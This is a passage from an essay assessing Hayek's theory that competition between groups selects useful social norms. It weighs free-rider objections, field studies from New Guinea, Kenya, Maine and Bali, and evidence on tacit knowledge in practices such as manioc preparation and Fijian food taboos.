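Hayek's argument requires competition between groups to favour rules that help the whole group. But individuals decide whether to follow a rule, and a rule that helps everyone may still burden each person who follows it. In *Spontaneous Market Order and Social Rules*, the economist Viktor Vanberg (1986) argued that free riders, who enjoy a rule's benefits without following it, can be expected to undermine such a rule from within the group. He thought Hayek moved too easily from saying that a practice benefits the people who adopt it to saying that it benefits their group.

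### The fisherman who slips out at night

Suppose a hundred fishers live in the village with the spring closure. A fisher who stays ashore gives up ten fish. This adds thirty fish to later catches, but the whole village shares those, so the fisher gets back only 0.3 of a fish. If everyone stays ashore, each ends up twenty fish better off. But anyone who slips out at night gains 9.7 fish, whatever the others do, so if villagers copy whoever is doing well, they will copy the cheats.

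Villages full of cheats may still lose out to villages that keep the closure. An equation that George Price published in 1970 shows how to weigh the two effects. In its simplest form, a costly norm spreads when

F × B > (1 − F) × C

where F is the share of all the variation in the norm that lies between groups, B is how much better a group does when everyone follows the norm than when nobody does, and C is how much worse a follower does than a cheat in the same group. Here B is twenty fish and C is ten, so the closure spreads only if more than a third of the variation lies between villages. If people move around and take their habits with them, F will be far smaller than that.

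The economist Geoffrey Hodgson replied to Vanberg in 1991 that biologists had not ruled out group selection as firmly as Vanberg supposed. That is true, but it shows only that group selection is possible. Luciano Andreozzi gives a better reply in *Hayek Reads the Literature on the Emergence of Norms*. He argues that Hayek used group selection to explain why one stable set of norms wins out over others, not to explain self-sacrifice.

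### Selection among stable norms

Suppose some villagers fine anyone who fishes during the closure, each taking 0.2 of a fish from the offender. Cheating gains a villager 9.7 fish, so he comes out ahead if thirty people enforce the closure and fine him six fish, but not if sixty do and fine him twelve. Cheating becomes unprofitable once there are forty-nine enforcers. A village with well over that number will keep observing the closure, a village with well under it will keep fishing all year, and no one person can profitably change either pattern. Economists call each pattern an equilibrium.

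Competition between villages can then shape norms much more easily. In a village with enough enforcers, cheats have no advantage for competition to outweigh, so it only has to favour villages at one equilibrium over villages at another.

This repair, which the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson did most to develop, raises the question of why anyone enforces the rule. In the fishing village example, enforcers benefit because they keep the fish. Boyd and Richerson suggested that people may also punish those who fail to punish. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, reviews experiments on this and finds little sign that people punish rule-breakers just for breaking a rule. They tend to punish when it will make others cooperate with them later. This is a difficulty for one version of the theory, but not for the fishing village example. Smith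 notes that enforcers keep the fines in many real systems for sharing water, pasture or fish.

The repair creates a problem for Hayek, because fines can hold a useless rule in place just as firmly as a useful one. A norm's stability inside a group is therefore no evidence that the norm is useful. Hayek's argument then depends on whether groups with different norms competed for long enough and whether the better norms won.

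### Where were the other Englands?

In *Hayek's Theory of Cultural Group Selection* (1987), Steele doubts that competition between groups shaped norms. He complains that Hayek never settled when selection took place, how one group replaced another, or which practices it favored. He argues that England's political institutions developed over centuries as people improvised, factions fought, and statesmen reacted to wars abroad, but "there were not thousands of separate Englands" for competition to select among.

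A high birth rate is an odd measure of a civilisation's success, because through much of history city populations had too few children to replace themselves and depended on migrants from the countryside. Conquest does not always spread the conquerors' norms, since they often take up the culture of the people they conquer. The grandchildren of the Scandinavians who seized Normandy, for example, spoke only French.

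Steele's most damaging point is that people have to reason in order to copy a successful group. They must notice that it is doing better, form a theory about which of its practices are responsible, and adopt enough of those practices to benefit. The theory may be wrong, as it was among the Pacific islanders whose "cargo cults" imitated Westerners in the hope of receiving Western goods, but the imitators are still reasoning. Hayek wanted the process to work without anyone understanding it.

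Whitman (1998), in *Hayek contra Pangloss on Evolutionary Systems*, defends Hayek against a different charge, that he thought evolved rules must be the best possible. Hayek denied this more than once. Whitman adds that selection could perfect a rule only with unlimited time and unchanging surroundings, and real societies have neither. This answers the charge, but it also makes it very important how much time selection has to work.

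### Clans that disappeared in New Guinea

In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson tried to measure how fast group selection could work. They used ethnographers' records to count how often groups disappeared in highland New Guinea, where small farming groups had fought one another with little interference from any state. The historian Peter Turchin, in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, gives their figure for one people, the Mae Enga, as 18 percent of clans every twenty-five years. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* cites 10 percent from the same study as a rate for New Guinea clans. Most members of a defeated clan survived, but the clan broke up and they joined other groups, often the winners.

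Soltis and his colleagues concluded that a useful norm would need roughly 500 to 1,000 years to spread through a region in this way. A simple calculation gives similar numbers. If clans without the norm die out at the Mae Enga rate of 18 percent, clans with it never die out, and growing clans split to fill the gaps, the norm takes about 550 years to go from a tenth of the clans to nine-tenths. It takes a little over 1,000 years if the rate is 10 percent, or if the norm only halves a clan's risk of dying out, from 18 percent to 9.

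Soltis and his colleagues estimated how fast a norm could spread but did not observe one spreading. A clan might also die out because it was small or unlucky, whatever its customs. Turchin is also puzzled that large societies never developed in New Guinea, even though farming there is almost as old as in the Middle East, about 35 percent of Mae Enga men died in wars, and clans disappeared all the time. Fierce competition between groups evidently does not guarantee that they find better ways to cooperate.

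### Whom would a Kenyan herder help?

*Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (Handley and Mathew, 2020) tested a prediction of the theory in northern Kenya, where the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana herd livestock, compete for pasture and water, and raid one another's cattle. If competition between culturally different groups has shaped their norms, people should feel more obliged to help those who share their culture than to help others.

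Handley and Mathew asked 759 people from nine clans whether they agreed with 49 statements about herding life, such as how to treat thieves or conduct a raid. They used the answers to calculate F for pairs of groups. If 70 percent of one group and 30 percent of another group of the same size agree with a statement, F for that statement is 0.16. Average F ranged from 0.002 to 0.058 between clans of the same people and between Turkana territories, and from 0.087 to 0.215 between the four peoples. At the values between peoples, the benefit to the group must be between about four and eleven times the loss to the individual to satisfy Price's inequality. Handley and Mathew also cite a genetic study of neighbouring peoples in the Congo in which F never exceeded 0.002, which would put the required ratio at about 500. Cultural differences between groups give group selection far more variation to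 act on than genetic differences do, largely because migrants can take up local customs but cannot change their genes.

Nearly all the participants also judged sixteen short stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger, for example by sharing a well or stealing livestock. Depending on the version, the stranger came from the same clan, another clan or another people. The more the two groups' norms differed, the fewer participants approved of the cooperative choice. A rise in F from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the predicted chance of approval.

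The result fits the theory, but also fits others. The analysis gave everyone who heard about a stranger from an unnamed neighbouring people the same value of F, an average over all six pairs of peoples. It therefore compares only a few levels of cultural difference, and much of the result reflects people favouring their own ethnic group. Cultural difference also had a correlation of 0.93 with geographic distance, which makes the two very hard to separate. Handley and Mathew answer that norms about raiding correlated least with distance and predicted cooperation best.

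They also argue that ordinary bargaining cannot explain the norms. In one Turkana area, raids cause half of adult male deaths and elders keep trying to negotiate peace, yet the norm of raiding other peoples survives. But a peace treaty needs someone to enforce it on both sides, so it could easily fail even if group selection had never shaped norms.

The stories measured what people approve of, which may differ from what they do. Smith gives the example of the Mukogodo, another Kenyan people, who say they prefer sons but invest more in their daughters. The Rendille also approved more often of helping the Samburu than of helping another Rendille clan, though they have more in common with the clan. The Rendille are few and militarily weak, and need the Samburu as friends. Handley and Mathew suggest that Rendille elders may have discussed this and shaped the norm accordingly.

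### Lobster gangs

Waring and Acheson (2017), in *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine*, looked for the same process in a modern industry with good records. A state licence legally entitles a Maine lobsterman to set traps, but in practice he also needs to belong to a "harbor gang", usually of eight to fifty boats. Gangs claim stretches of sea and cut the lines of outsiders' traps, which is illegal and sometimes leads to violence. Around 1960, fishermen from upper Muscongus Bay began pushing into the outer bay, and after years of trap-cutting they won a share of it.

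Waring and Acheson then took six conservation measures and asked at what level each had succeeded. Two needed no group selection, because they cost a fisherman almost nothing or saved him work. Some fishermen liked one of these, an escape hole for undersized lobsters, so much that they kept it secret.

Trap limits were harder to establish, because each fisherman gains by setting more traps and all of them lose when everyone does. Proposals for a statewide limit failed in seventeen successive legislatures. In the 1970s four island gangs, most of them small and all close-knit, set their own limits. One of them, Swan's Island, later won legal protection for its waters with a limit of 475 traps, and incomes there rose. Monhegan got similar protection in 1998, and people on a third island saw the benefits and asked for the same protection but did not get it. The state divided the coast into seven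 self-governing zones in 1995, and within three years every zone had voted for a limit.

This is good evidence that groups facing the same problem adopt different rules and that some of those rules spread, but it is weaker evidence of selection between gangs. Gangs seldom die out. Waring and Acheson found no direct evidence that gangs copied one another's territorial tactics, and they sorted the measures by level after the fact. Most importantly, the islanders knew what a trap limit was for. They held meetings, lobbied officials and voted, which is much closer to Steele's account of social change than to Hayek's.

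### Competing or redesigning

Boyd, Richerson and their colleagues argue that cultural group selection requires only that groups differ in their culture, that the differences persist, and that some of them affect which groups succeed. Smith accepts that this has happened on a large scale, as when farmers displaced hunter-gatherers. The disagreement is about how groups come to have good norms. In most of the models, groups settle into different stable norms more or less by chance, and competition then determines which norms spread. Smith thinks people more often see that a norm is working badly and change it to suit themselves. Since most people do better in a group that functions well, the result is often good for the group too.

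Smith's best example is the fishing village of Alanya, in Turkey, where fishers were taking too many fish in the 1970s. After a decade of trial and error, they agreed on a system of fishing rights that benefited everyone and made cheating easy to spot. They did not copy a more successful village, and no rival drove them to it. He also points to studies in which cooperation among foragers changed within a single generation, far too quickly for the slow extinction of groups to explain.

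A few well-documented cases show that norms can change through piecemeal revision by people who understand their reasons for revising them, a possibility Hayek left out when he contrasted deliberate design with blind selection. These cases cannot show how most norms arose, because people who redesign a rule are more likely to leave a record than people who adopt one gradually without planning to.

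### How finely could selection tune a norm?

Selection by the death of groups is slow even when a norm makes a large difference to survival, and too slow to matter when the difference is small. Suppose a group's chance of dying out in each generation is 10 percent with an eight-week fishing closure and 9.5 percent with a seven-week one. By the same calculation as before, the shorter closure would take about 20,000 years to spread from a tenth of the groups to nine-tenths. People have farmed for little more than half that time, and over such a period luck would affect the outcome far more than so small an advantage.

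Groups also compete with all their norms at once, so a successful group can spread useless customs along with useful ones. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* reports a related doubt from the philosopher Kim Sterelny. People learn from many others and from their own experience, so a cultural trait often has no clear line of descent, which makes it hard for selection to build up small improvements.

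At most, then, the death of groups could eliminate disastrous norms or spread very helpful ones over many centuries of fairly stable conditions. Imitation and migration can work within a few years, as in the Maine zones. But fast copying is only as good as the copiers' judgment about what to copy, so it gives little support to the idea that a norm holds knowledge beyond anyone's understanding.

### Did competition select the market?

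*F. A. Hayek's Thinking in the Light of Evolutionary Science* (Perote-Peña, 2025) argues that recent work on altruism, status and group selection largely vindicates Hayek. That work does make his general mechanism more respectable than it was in the 1980s. But Hayek also claimed that group selection had favoured private property, contract and trade with strangers, and that imposing equality "must stop further evolution". Evidence that groups compete does not show that competition favoured those particular rules.

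Steele points out that property, trade and contract exist in most of the small-scale societies anthropologists have studied, and that none of those societies looks like Hayek's original sharing band. Hardly any evidence could count against the theory if its defenders replied that the bands without such rules had all lost out to other groups. Vanberg points out that there is no "market as such", only markets with particular rules. So even if trading peoples did outgrow the rest, we would not know which rules of inheritance, bankruptcy or poor relief had helped them.

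If anything, the field studies favour other norms. Maine's gangs protect their catches by keeping newcomers out and wrecking competitors' equipment. In Kenya, people approved least of cooperating when the story was about trusting a stranger to sell one's cow in town and bring back the money. This takes more trust than a cash sale, but long-distance trade has often depended on it. People approved most of taking an injured man to hospital and sharing relief food with a hungry woman, and their approval in these cases fell least as the stranger's culture grew more different from their own. Hayek, however, thought of sharing according to need as a feeling left over from the small band.

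## Can a practice work when its followers cannot say why?

Competition between groups is probably too slow to explain finely tuned customs, but people can arrive at a good custom in other ways without understanding it. Anthropologists have described several practices, most of them involving food, that seem to work although their followers cannot explain them. Philosophers had already asked the related question of how much of their knowledge people can put into words.

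### Knowing how to ride a bicycle

In a 1945 lecture, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is true, such as that Paris lies on the Seine, from knowing how to do something, such as tie a knot. He argued that some skill must come before any rule. Many philosophers had assumed that acting intelligently means consulting a rule in one's head and then applying it. But people can consult rules well or badly, and if doing that well meant consulting another rule, they would need yet another rule for that, and could never act. The argument is sound, but it doesn't settle whether people can describe the skill afterwards. A chess player who finds a good move at a glance can often explain it when the game is over.

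Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example was cycling. A cyclist who starts to fall steers towards the falling side, and Polanyi worked out that, for a given tilt, the sharpness of the turn should vary inversely with the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright.

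Polanyi also thought that a craft is usually lost for good if nobody practises it for a generation. He gave the example of Stradivari's violins, which he believed modern makers had failed to equal despite studying them with microscopes and chemistry. But in blind tests that Claudia Fritz and colleagues ran in 2012 and 2014, most violinists preferred a new violin to the old Italian ones. People may sometimes think a craft is beyond recovery because they revere what it produced.

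The political philosopher Michael Oakeshott brought the idea into politics in his 1947 essay *Rationalism in Politics*. He distinguished technical knowledge, which people can set out in rules and learn from a book, from practical knowledge, which exists only in use and which an apprentice learns by working beside someone who has it. Baking takes both. A recipe can tell a baker to knead the dough until it is ready, but not how ready dough feels. Oakeshott accused rationalists of counting only technical knowledge as knowledge. According to VoegelinView's *Hayek and Oakeshott on Rationalism*, Hayek partly shared this mistake, because he defended customs as useful but "nonrational", whereas Oakeshott thought that people who act from practical knowledge are already reasoning.

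### What a statement leaves out

Someone who says that a tradition holds tacit knowledge may mean that nobody has stated the knowledge, that nobody could state it, or that a statement of it would leave something out. If nobody has stated it because nobody has asked, an investigator can write it down, and reformers can weigh it like any other evidence. The tradition would then need special protection only until the investigator had finished. To justify protection beyond that point, its defenders have to show that the knowledge cannot be put into words, or that a written account would be a poor substitute for the practice.

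Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, give the distance people keep in conversation as an example of a norm that they cannot put into standard words. A researcher with a tape measure could still find the usual distance in a given town, and a neural network could probably learn it from enough video. But the usual distance leaves out how people adjust to a noisy room or a friend in tears, so people can state this norm only roughly.

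Explaining a practice might also stop it from working. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives a possible example in his 2016 book *The Secret of Our Success*, which The Scholar's Stage's *Tradition is smarter than you are* quotes at length. Naskapi hunters in Labrador heated a caribou's shoulder blade over coals and read the cracks as a map of where to hunt. Caribou avoid places where they keep meeting hunters, so it may be best to choose a place at random, and Henrich suggests that the cracks made the choice random. A hunter who stopped believing in the bones might return to his favourite spots. However, this is a guess about how the ritual worked, and a hunter who understood the reason for it could still choose at random by rolling dice.

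In *The Cultural Transmission of Tacit Knowledge* (2022), Helena Miton and Simon DeDeo used a mathematical model to propose how beginners learn skills that experts cannot describe. In the model, the parts of a skill constrain one another, as a violinist's grip affects the wrist and elbow. The teacher corrects only a few parts, and the student gets the rest right by making everything fit together, though neither could describe the result. The model predicts that some students will become nearly perfect while others with the same teaching do very badly, and that a community can almost never recover a skill it has lost. The second prediction gives some support to Polanyi's claim about lost crafts, though it comes from a model and not from records of real apprentices.

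### Washing the poison out of manioc

Ryle, Polanyi and Oakeshott wrote mainly about people who cannot fully describe what they do. The Tukanoan women of the Colombian Amazon, who make bread from a poisonous root, can show anyone the steps, but Henrich argues that they cannot say why all the steps matter.

Manioc, also called cassava, is a root whose bitter varieties contain compounds that release cyanide. Tukanoans grow bitter manioc anyway. *Why “Bitter” Cassava?* (Wilson and Dufour, 2002) found that it yields more than the sweet kind, probably because it resists pests and disease better.

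To prepare manioc, a woman scrapes and grates the roots, then washes the pulp to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. She boils the liquid to make a drink, and leaves the starch and fibre for two more days before baking them. Grating breaks open the root's cells, which lets an enzyme break down the poisonous compounds, and the cyanide then escapes into the air or water. This work takes up about a quarter of her day.

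Suppose a cook saves time by just boiling her cassava. Boiling removes the bitterness and prevents the vomiting and diarrhoea that a large dose causes, so her family would notice nothing wrong. Enough cyanide would remain to give them goitre or nerve damage years later, when they would have little reason to blame the cooking. Some of the harm may never be obvious. Badly prepared cassava can cause konzo, a permanent paralysis of the legs. *Cassava and Mental Deficits* (McNeil, 2013) reported that children in places where konzo is common may have mental deficits even if they walk normally.

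Portuguese traders took manioc to West Africa in the early seventeenth century without the Amazonian methods of preparing it. It grew well in poor, dry soil and became a staple across much of the continent. Some African peoples developed good methods, but chronic cyanide poisoning is still a serious problem there. Henrich takes this as evidence that people cannot easily work out a safe method. He is probably right, but konzo, a paralysis linked to cyanide from manioc, mostly affects people who also eat too little protein, so the fish in Amazonian diets may have helped protect people there.

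In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander concluded from cases like this that for most of history "using reason would get you killed". Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that Tukanoan women are acting on faith. Anyone can notice that the laborious early steps remove the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness. Only the final wait seems pointless, but Darna Dufour, whose measurements Henrich had relied on, told Mercier and Morin that it gives the bread a sourdough taste and a better texture, and takes time but no effort. They admit that Tukanoans may like the taste only because their bread has always had it. Either way, the women have a reason to wait that has nothing to do with cyanide, and they might stop if tastes changed.

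### Why women in Zaire cut the soaking short

Banea, Poulter and Rosling, in *Shortcuts in cassava processing and risk of dietary cyanide exposure in Zaire*, studied women in the Bandundu region who gave up a safe method of preparing cassava. They used to soak the roots for four or five nights. After a new highway to the capital opened in 1975, traders began asking for firmer roots that would survive the lorry ride, and women cut the soaking to two nights or even one. Most said they did it to sell more. Their families often ate these roots too in the dry season, although the women knew that people could be dizzy and vomiting within hours. The women were poor and took a risk they partly understood, so they are not an example of people reasoning their way out of a tradition they failed to understand.

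In a neighbouring region without konzo, women treated four nights of soaking as the absolute minimum. In Bandundu nobody mentioned a minimum, and women judged by whether the roots floated or gave off bubbles. A plain rule may have protected people better than practised judgement, though a reader of Oakeshott might expect the opposite. But the people in the region without konzo were also less poor, and their main dish could be made only from soft, well-soaked roots.

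Banea and colleagues then had two village women make flour by three of the shortcuts. Small pieces from roots soaked for one night contained 26 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram, and those from roots soaked for two nights contained 185. The safe level is about 10. The extra night had softened the roots so much that the pieces dried out before the poison could break down. A cook who added a night as a precaution could have made the flour seven times as poisonous. This is good evidence that the steps of a practice can interact in ways its followers would not foresee, though the researchers discovered the problem with a single experiment.

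### Fish that pregnant women avoid

On Yasawa Island in Fiji, women avoid certain sea creatures while they are pregnant or breastfeeding. Large reef fish can carry ciguatera, a toxin that starts in microbes living on seaweed and builds up as fish eat one another. The toxin can harm an unborn child and pass into breast milk. Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, asked women in three villages about seventeen kinds of food. More than 87 percent said pregnant women must not eat moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark or sea turtle, which were the most dangerous foods on the list. Hardly anyone avoided yams, fruit or shellfish.

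In 75 women's recollections of 269 pregnancies, the chance of fish poisoning was 7 percent a year in ordinary times, 4.3 percent in pregnancy and 2.7 percent while breastfeeding. Henrich and Henrich acknowledge that this does not prove the taboos lowered the risk. Nearly every woman kept them, which left no comparison group, and many women could not stand the smell of any fish in early pregnancy.

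Women mostly learned the taboos from their mothers, grandmothers and mothers-in-law, and some also from elders or a few respected "wise women". Fewer than 5 percent mentioned their own experience. When the researchers asked for reasons, many women said they did not know or that it was the custom, and some said that shark would give the baby rough skin. They were wrong about the skin but right that these fish can harm a baby. Fish poisoning was also common, and 58 percent of the adults interviewed had had it. A woman who reasoned from what she knew might well have avoided much the same fish.

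The same way of learning also produces useless taboos. A minority of women avoided freshwater eels, which are harmless. Henrich and Henrich think these women were extending the taboo on moray eels to a similar-looking animal. The same women also agreed less with their neighbours about the other foods. On Yasawa, the taboos almost everyone shared were a better guide to poison than those only some people kept, but a villager could not have known this without someone testing the fish.

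### A faster wheel

In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues published a laboratory test of whether people can improve something without understanding it. They gave French students a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes. Each student had five tries to make the wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible, then passed the last two settings and speeds to the next student in a chain of five. Across fourteen chains, the average speed rose from 124 to 146 metres an hour, close to the maximum of about 154. Students also took a ten-question test on which of two wheels would roll faster. The first students in the chains scored about 4.6 on average and the last about 4.5.

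In another fourteen chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but the wheels improved no faster. A wheel's speed depends on how near the weights are to the axle and on where its centre of mass starts, and most theories covered only one of these factors or neither. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other one worse, probably because they tried a narrower range of settings. A half-true explanation can discourage people from looking further, which is another way that putting knowledge into words can lose some of it.

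François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon were not convinced, and repeated the experiment with longer tests and a comparison group of people who had never seen the wheel. Osiurak and Reynaud had already argued, in *The elephant in the room*, that theories of culture neglect people's ability to reason about physical objects. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* reports the Lyon group's finding that understanding did rise as the wheels improved. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran a third version with ninety people in Gothenburg, described in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. They reproduced the original results but concluded that the experiment records what people do and cannot reveal how they think.

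This seems right, and Ryle would have expected it. A student can have a feel for the wheel and still do badly on a quiz about it. Even in the first experiment, the students tended to put the weights where they would help the wheel start, so they were not choosing settings blindly. The experiments show that people can improve something beyond what they can explain, but not that they can do it without any insight.

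### Water temples in Bali

The Balinese practice of timing rice crops through temples is closer to a social norm than making manioc bread is, because it works only if many farmers keep to it. The American anthropologist J. Stephen Lansing described it in *Priests and Programmers* (1991). Farmers who share a water source belong to an association called a subak, and groups of subaks agree on planting dates at a water temple. If neighbouring fields all lie fallow together, the rats and insects starve. But if every field on a river follows the same schedule, they all need the most water in the same weeks. The temples coordinated groups of farms large enough to control pests and small enough to spread out the demand for water.

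In the 1970s the Indonesian government wanted more rice and told farmers to plant new, fast-growing varieties as often as they could, regardless of the temple calendar. Water ran short, pests moved from field to field, and farmers lost large parts of their harvests. Many went back to the temple schedules. In 1993 Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer built a computer model of 172 subaks on two rivers. Simulated harvests were best when subaks coordinated on about the scale that the temples used. When each subak copied whichever neighbour had the best harvest, similar groups formed without anyone planning them.

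Other anthropologists disputed this interpretation. Stefan Helmreich objected in 1999 that the model left out kings, colonial officials and the modern state, and so made a political history look like a natural process. Brigitta Hauser-Schäublin argued in 2003 that Balinese rulers had played a much larger part in irrigation than Lansing allowed. If so, some of the order came from people with the power to plan it. The model shows only that copying could have produced the temple system. The failure of the new schedules is also hard to interpret, because the government introduced new seeds and pesticides at the same time.

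Balinese farmers also understood a good deal of what they were doing. When Lansing and the economist John Miller asked farmers whether pests or water shortages worried them more, those upstream tended to say pests and those downstream water. Upstream farmers were willing to share their water because they needed the farmers below them to plant at the same time to control pests. The planners in the 1970s did not see what the temples were for, though they could have asked the farmers.

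### From craft to morality

Defenders of tradition usually care less about manioc than about norms such as those on marriage, property and punishment. These are much harder to improve by trial and error. A student saw the wheel's speed after every try, and a Balinese farmer sees the harvest within months. A rule about divorce may take a generation to have its full effect, and by then wages, laws and beliefs will have changed too. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* notes that a technique can improve without anyone understanding it, provided that people selectively copy successful solutions. But if a whole village keeps the same divorce rule, nobody there can see how families would do under a different one.

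People also disagree about what counts as success. Nobody wants cyanide in the bread, but two people who agree that a strict divorce rule holds many families together and keeps some wives with violent husbands may still judge the rule differently. People's goals can also change to suit the practice. Winters and Charbonneau (2025), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, built a computer model in which a society's techniques and goals evolve together, so a technique can come to fit a goal because the goal has changed. The Tukanoan taste for sour bread may be a harmless example. This is more serious with a moral norm, because people may approve of its results only because they grew up under it.

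Some moral skills do get quick feedback. A nurse who has given bad news to hundreds of families has seen how each one reacted, and may know when to stop talking without being able to explain how. Oakeshott thought that moral principles were only summaries of this kind of practice, and he was probably right about tact. But this is a reason to trust an experienced nurse, not an old rule. People can state the rule that the eldest son inherits the farm but may be unable to give a good reason for it, and the nurse's skill is no evidence that one exists. The people of St Kilda may have had no better explanation for dressing newborns' umbilical cords with fulmar oil than Fijian women had for avoiding shark.

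Scientists explained the manioc and the Fijian taboos once they studied them, so most of this unstated knowledge could be put into words, though that could take a long time. Native American cooks treated maize with lime or ash, which frees the vitamin niacin, and for centuries people who followed this custom did better than those who ignored it. Europeans adopted the crop without the treatment, and according to Slate Star Codex about three million Americans developed vitamin deficiencies before scientists identified the missing vitamin in 1937.

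But once people can say why a practice works, they can also improve it. Banea and colleagues thought the advice for Bandundu might be as simple as "Stick to grandmother's methods." *Making cassava flour safe using the wetting method* describes a step that other researchers added, in which the cook dampens the flour and spreads it out for a few hours so that the remaining cyanide escapes. Australian National University's *Konzo and cassava* reports that the university's researchers have since prevented konzo for the first time, in the district where a doctor first described it in 1938.

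Researchers can study moral norms as well, though less conclusively. The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers (2006) compared American states that began at different times to let one spouse divorce without the other's consent. After the change, fewer women killed themselves and domestic violence fell. Someone who believes that marriage vows bind for life could accept these findings and still oppose the change.

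## Does a norm's survival show that it is good?

Researchers have studied few moral norms as closely as American divorce law, so people often have little to judge a norm by except its age. According to the survivorship objection, age is a poor guide because we see only the norms that lasted, and they may have lasted for reasons unrelated to their value.

We can sometimes judge quality by looking only at survivors. An old house is probably well built, since badly built houses tend to fall down. The same reasoning applies to an old norm only if bad norms also tend to disappear.

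### How much can a thousand years show?

Suppose that half of all new norms are good and half are bad. A good norm has a 95 percent chance of lasting through any given century, and a bad one has a 90 percent chance. Bad norms therefore disappear at twice the rate of good ones, which sounds like a fairly strict test. After ten centuries about 60 percent of the good norms remain (0.95^10), and about 35 percent of the bad ones (0.90^10). Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a surviving norm is good:

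0.599 / (0.599 + 0.349) ≈ 0.63

A thousand years of survival has raised the chance that the norm is good from 50 percent to 63 percent. At this rate, a norm would have to last about 5,400 years for that chance to reach 95 percent.

If bad norms had a 50 percent chance of lasting a century, a norm that lasted one century would have a 66 percent chance of being good. That figure depends mostly on how much more often bad norms disappear than good ones. If both were equally likely to last, the chance would stay at its initial 50 percent however old the norm was.

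The chance that a surviving norm is good also depends on how many new norms are good to begin with. If only one in five is, a norm that has lasted ten centuries under the original test still has only a 30 percent chance of being good.

These survival rates are invented, and the real ones are very hard to estimate. A historian who found that 63 percent of a country's old norms were good could not tell whether people had dropped the bad ones over time or had chosen well to begin with. To find out, the historian would need a record of the norms that people dropped, and few societies kept one.

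### Burning fish for the sea god

Bad norms may last partly because people punish anyone who breaks them. Suppose a hundred fishers must each burn five fish every season to honour a sea god, and the burning does nobody any good. If someone refuses, each of the other ninety-nine takes 0.2 of a fish from him, and they fine anyone who fails to collect. A fisher who obeys loses five fish, and one who refuses loses 19.8. Once everyone obeys, nobody has to be fined, so enforcing the custom takes almost no effort, even though the village destroys 500 fish a season.

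In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, Boyd and Richerson (1992) used a mathematical model to show that punishment can sustain almost any behaviour, provided that breaking the rule leaves a person worse off than keeping it. But punishing people usually takes effort, so someone who obeys a rule and leaves the punishing to others does better than someone who does both (Henrich and Boyd 2001). Punishing people who fail to punish would solve this, though Smith's review found little sign that people do so. The same problem affects the enforcement of good norms, so it is little evidence that bad ones disappear faster.

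Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, tested whether people would enforce a harmful rule. They gave money to groups of four, whose members could keep it or put it into a common pot. In one version, each unit in the pot returned 0.2 units to every member, so the group got back only 0.8 of what it put in, and everyone would have done best to contribute nothing. People contributed 0.7 units a round on average when they could not punish one another, and 3.4 when they could. Over twenty rounds, the extra contributions cost each person 10.8 units, before counting the cost of the punishments.

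The researchers then showed the instructions to 115 other people and paid them for guessing which opinion was most common. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate. Thirty of the 115 had also seen records of games with punishment, and those who saw more punishment condemned non-contributors more strongly. Seeing people punished for breaking a rule may make the rule look right.

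The participants probably brought the rule with them from ordinary life, where contributing usually helps. Twenty rounds cannot show that a harmful norm would last for centuries, especially since nobody could leave for a group that had dropped it. Still, the experiment weakens the claim that people will stop enforcing a rule once it starts to cost them money.

*Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms* describes a model in which harmful norms are just as likely to evolve as beneficial ones, because a norm's evolution depends on how much it burdens the individual, not on what it does for the group. If real norms worked like this, a norm's age would be no evidence of its value unless something else, such as competition between groups, later removed the harmful ones.

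### Customs that travel together

A useless gene can spread because it lies close to a useful one on the same chromosome. Biologists call this hitchhiking, and Whitman suggests that religions may carry customs along in much the same way. Hayek thought "some powerful or magic faiths" had kept useful customs going long enough for their benefits to appear. Such a faith might then spread because of those customs, even if it also made people slower to learn how the world works.

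Suppose a village has a 90 percent chance of lasting a century. Honest weights and measures raise this to 95 percent by attracting traders, and a ban on shellfish lowers it by one point because people go hungry in bad winters. Villages with both rules have a 94 percent chance, so they tend to outlast villages with neither, and the ban spreads. Selection can work against the ban only if some villages have honest weights without it. Even then, if the two kinds of village start out equally common, villages without the ban will outnumber those with it by only about 11 percent after a thousand years.

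Sometimes the same trait has both good and bad effects. Whitman mentions the gene behind sickle-cell anaemia, which also gives some protection against malaria. A reformer who finds a harmful custom in a flourishing society therefore has to ask whether it also does something useful. Perhaps the shellfish ban prevents poisoning in summer, but the village's success isn't evidence that it does, because the village would have flourished either way.

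### Better than which rivals?

Postema argued, following the philosopher Gerald Gaus, that competition tests a group's rules only against those of its actual rivals, so the winning rules need not be the best possible. Suppose there are a hundred possible rules for managing a fishery that an expert could rank from best to worst, and three villages each adopt one at random. If the village with the best rule always wins, the winning rule will rank about 25th on average. With forty villages, it would rank second or third on average. So how good a winning rule is likely to be depends heavily on how many different rules it beat.

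A group can also get stuck with a fairly good set of rules because it cannot improve them one at a time. Suppose fishers in one village share their nets and divide the catch equally, and get ten fish each. In another village, fishers own their nets and keep what they catch, and get twelve each. If the first village introduces private nets but still divides the catch, nobody bothers to mend a net when the others get most of the benefit, and the catch falls to eight each. If it keeps the shared nets but lets people keep what they catch, they wear the nets out, and the catch falls to seven each. A village that tries either change alone will therefore go back to its old rules. Biologists call such a position a local peak, because every small change from it makes things worse.

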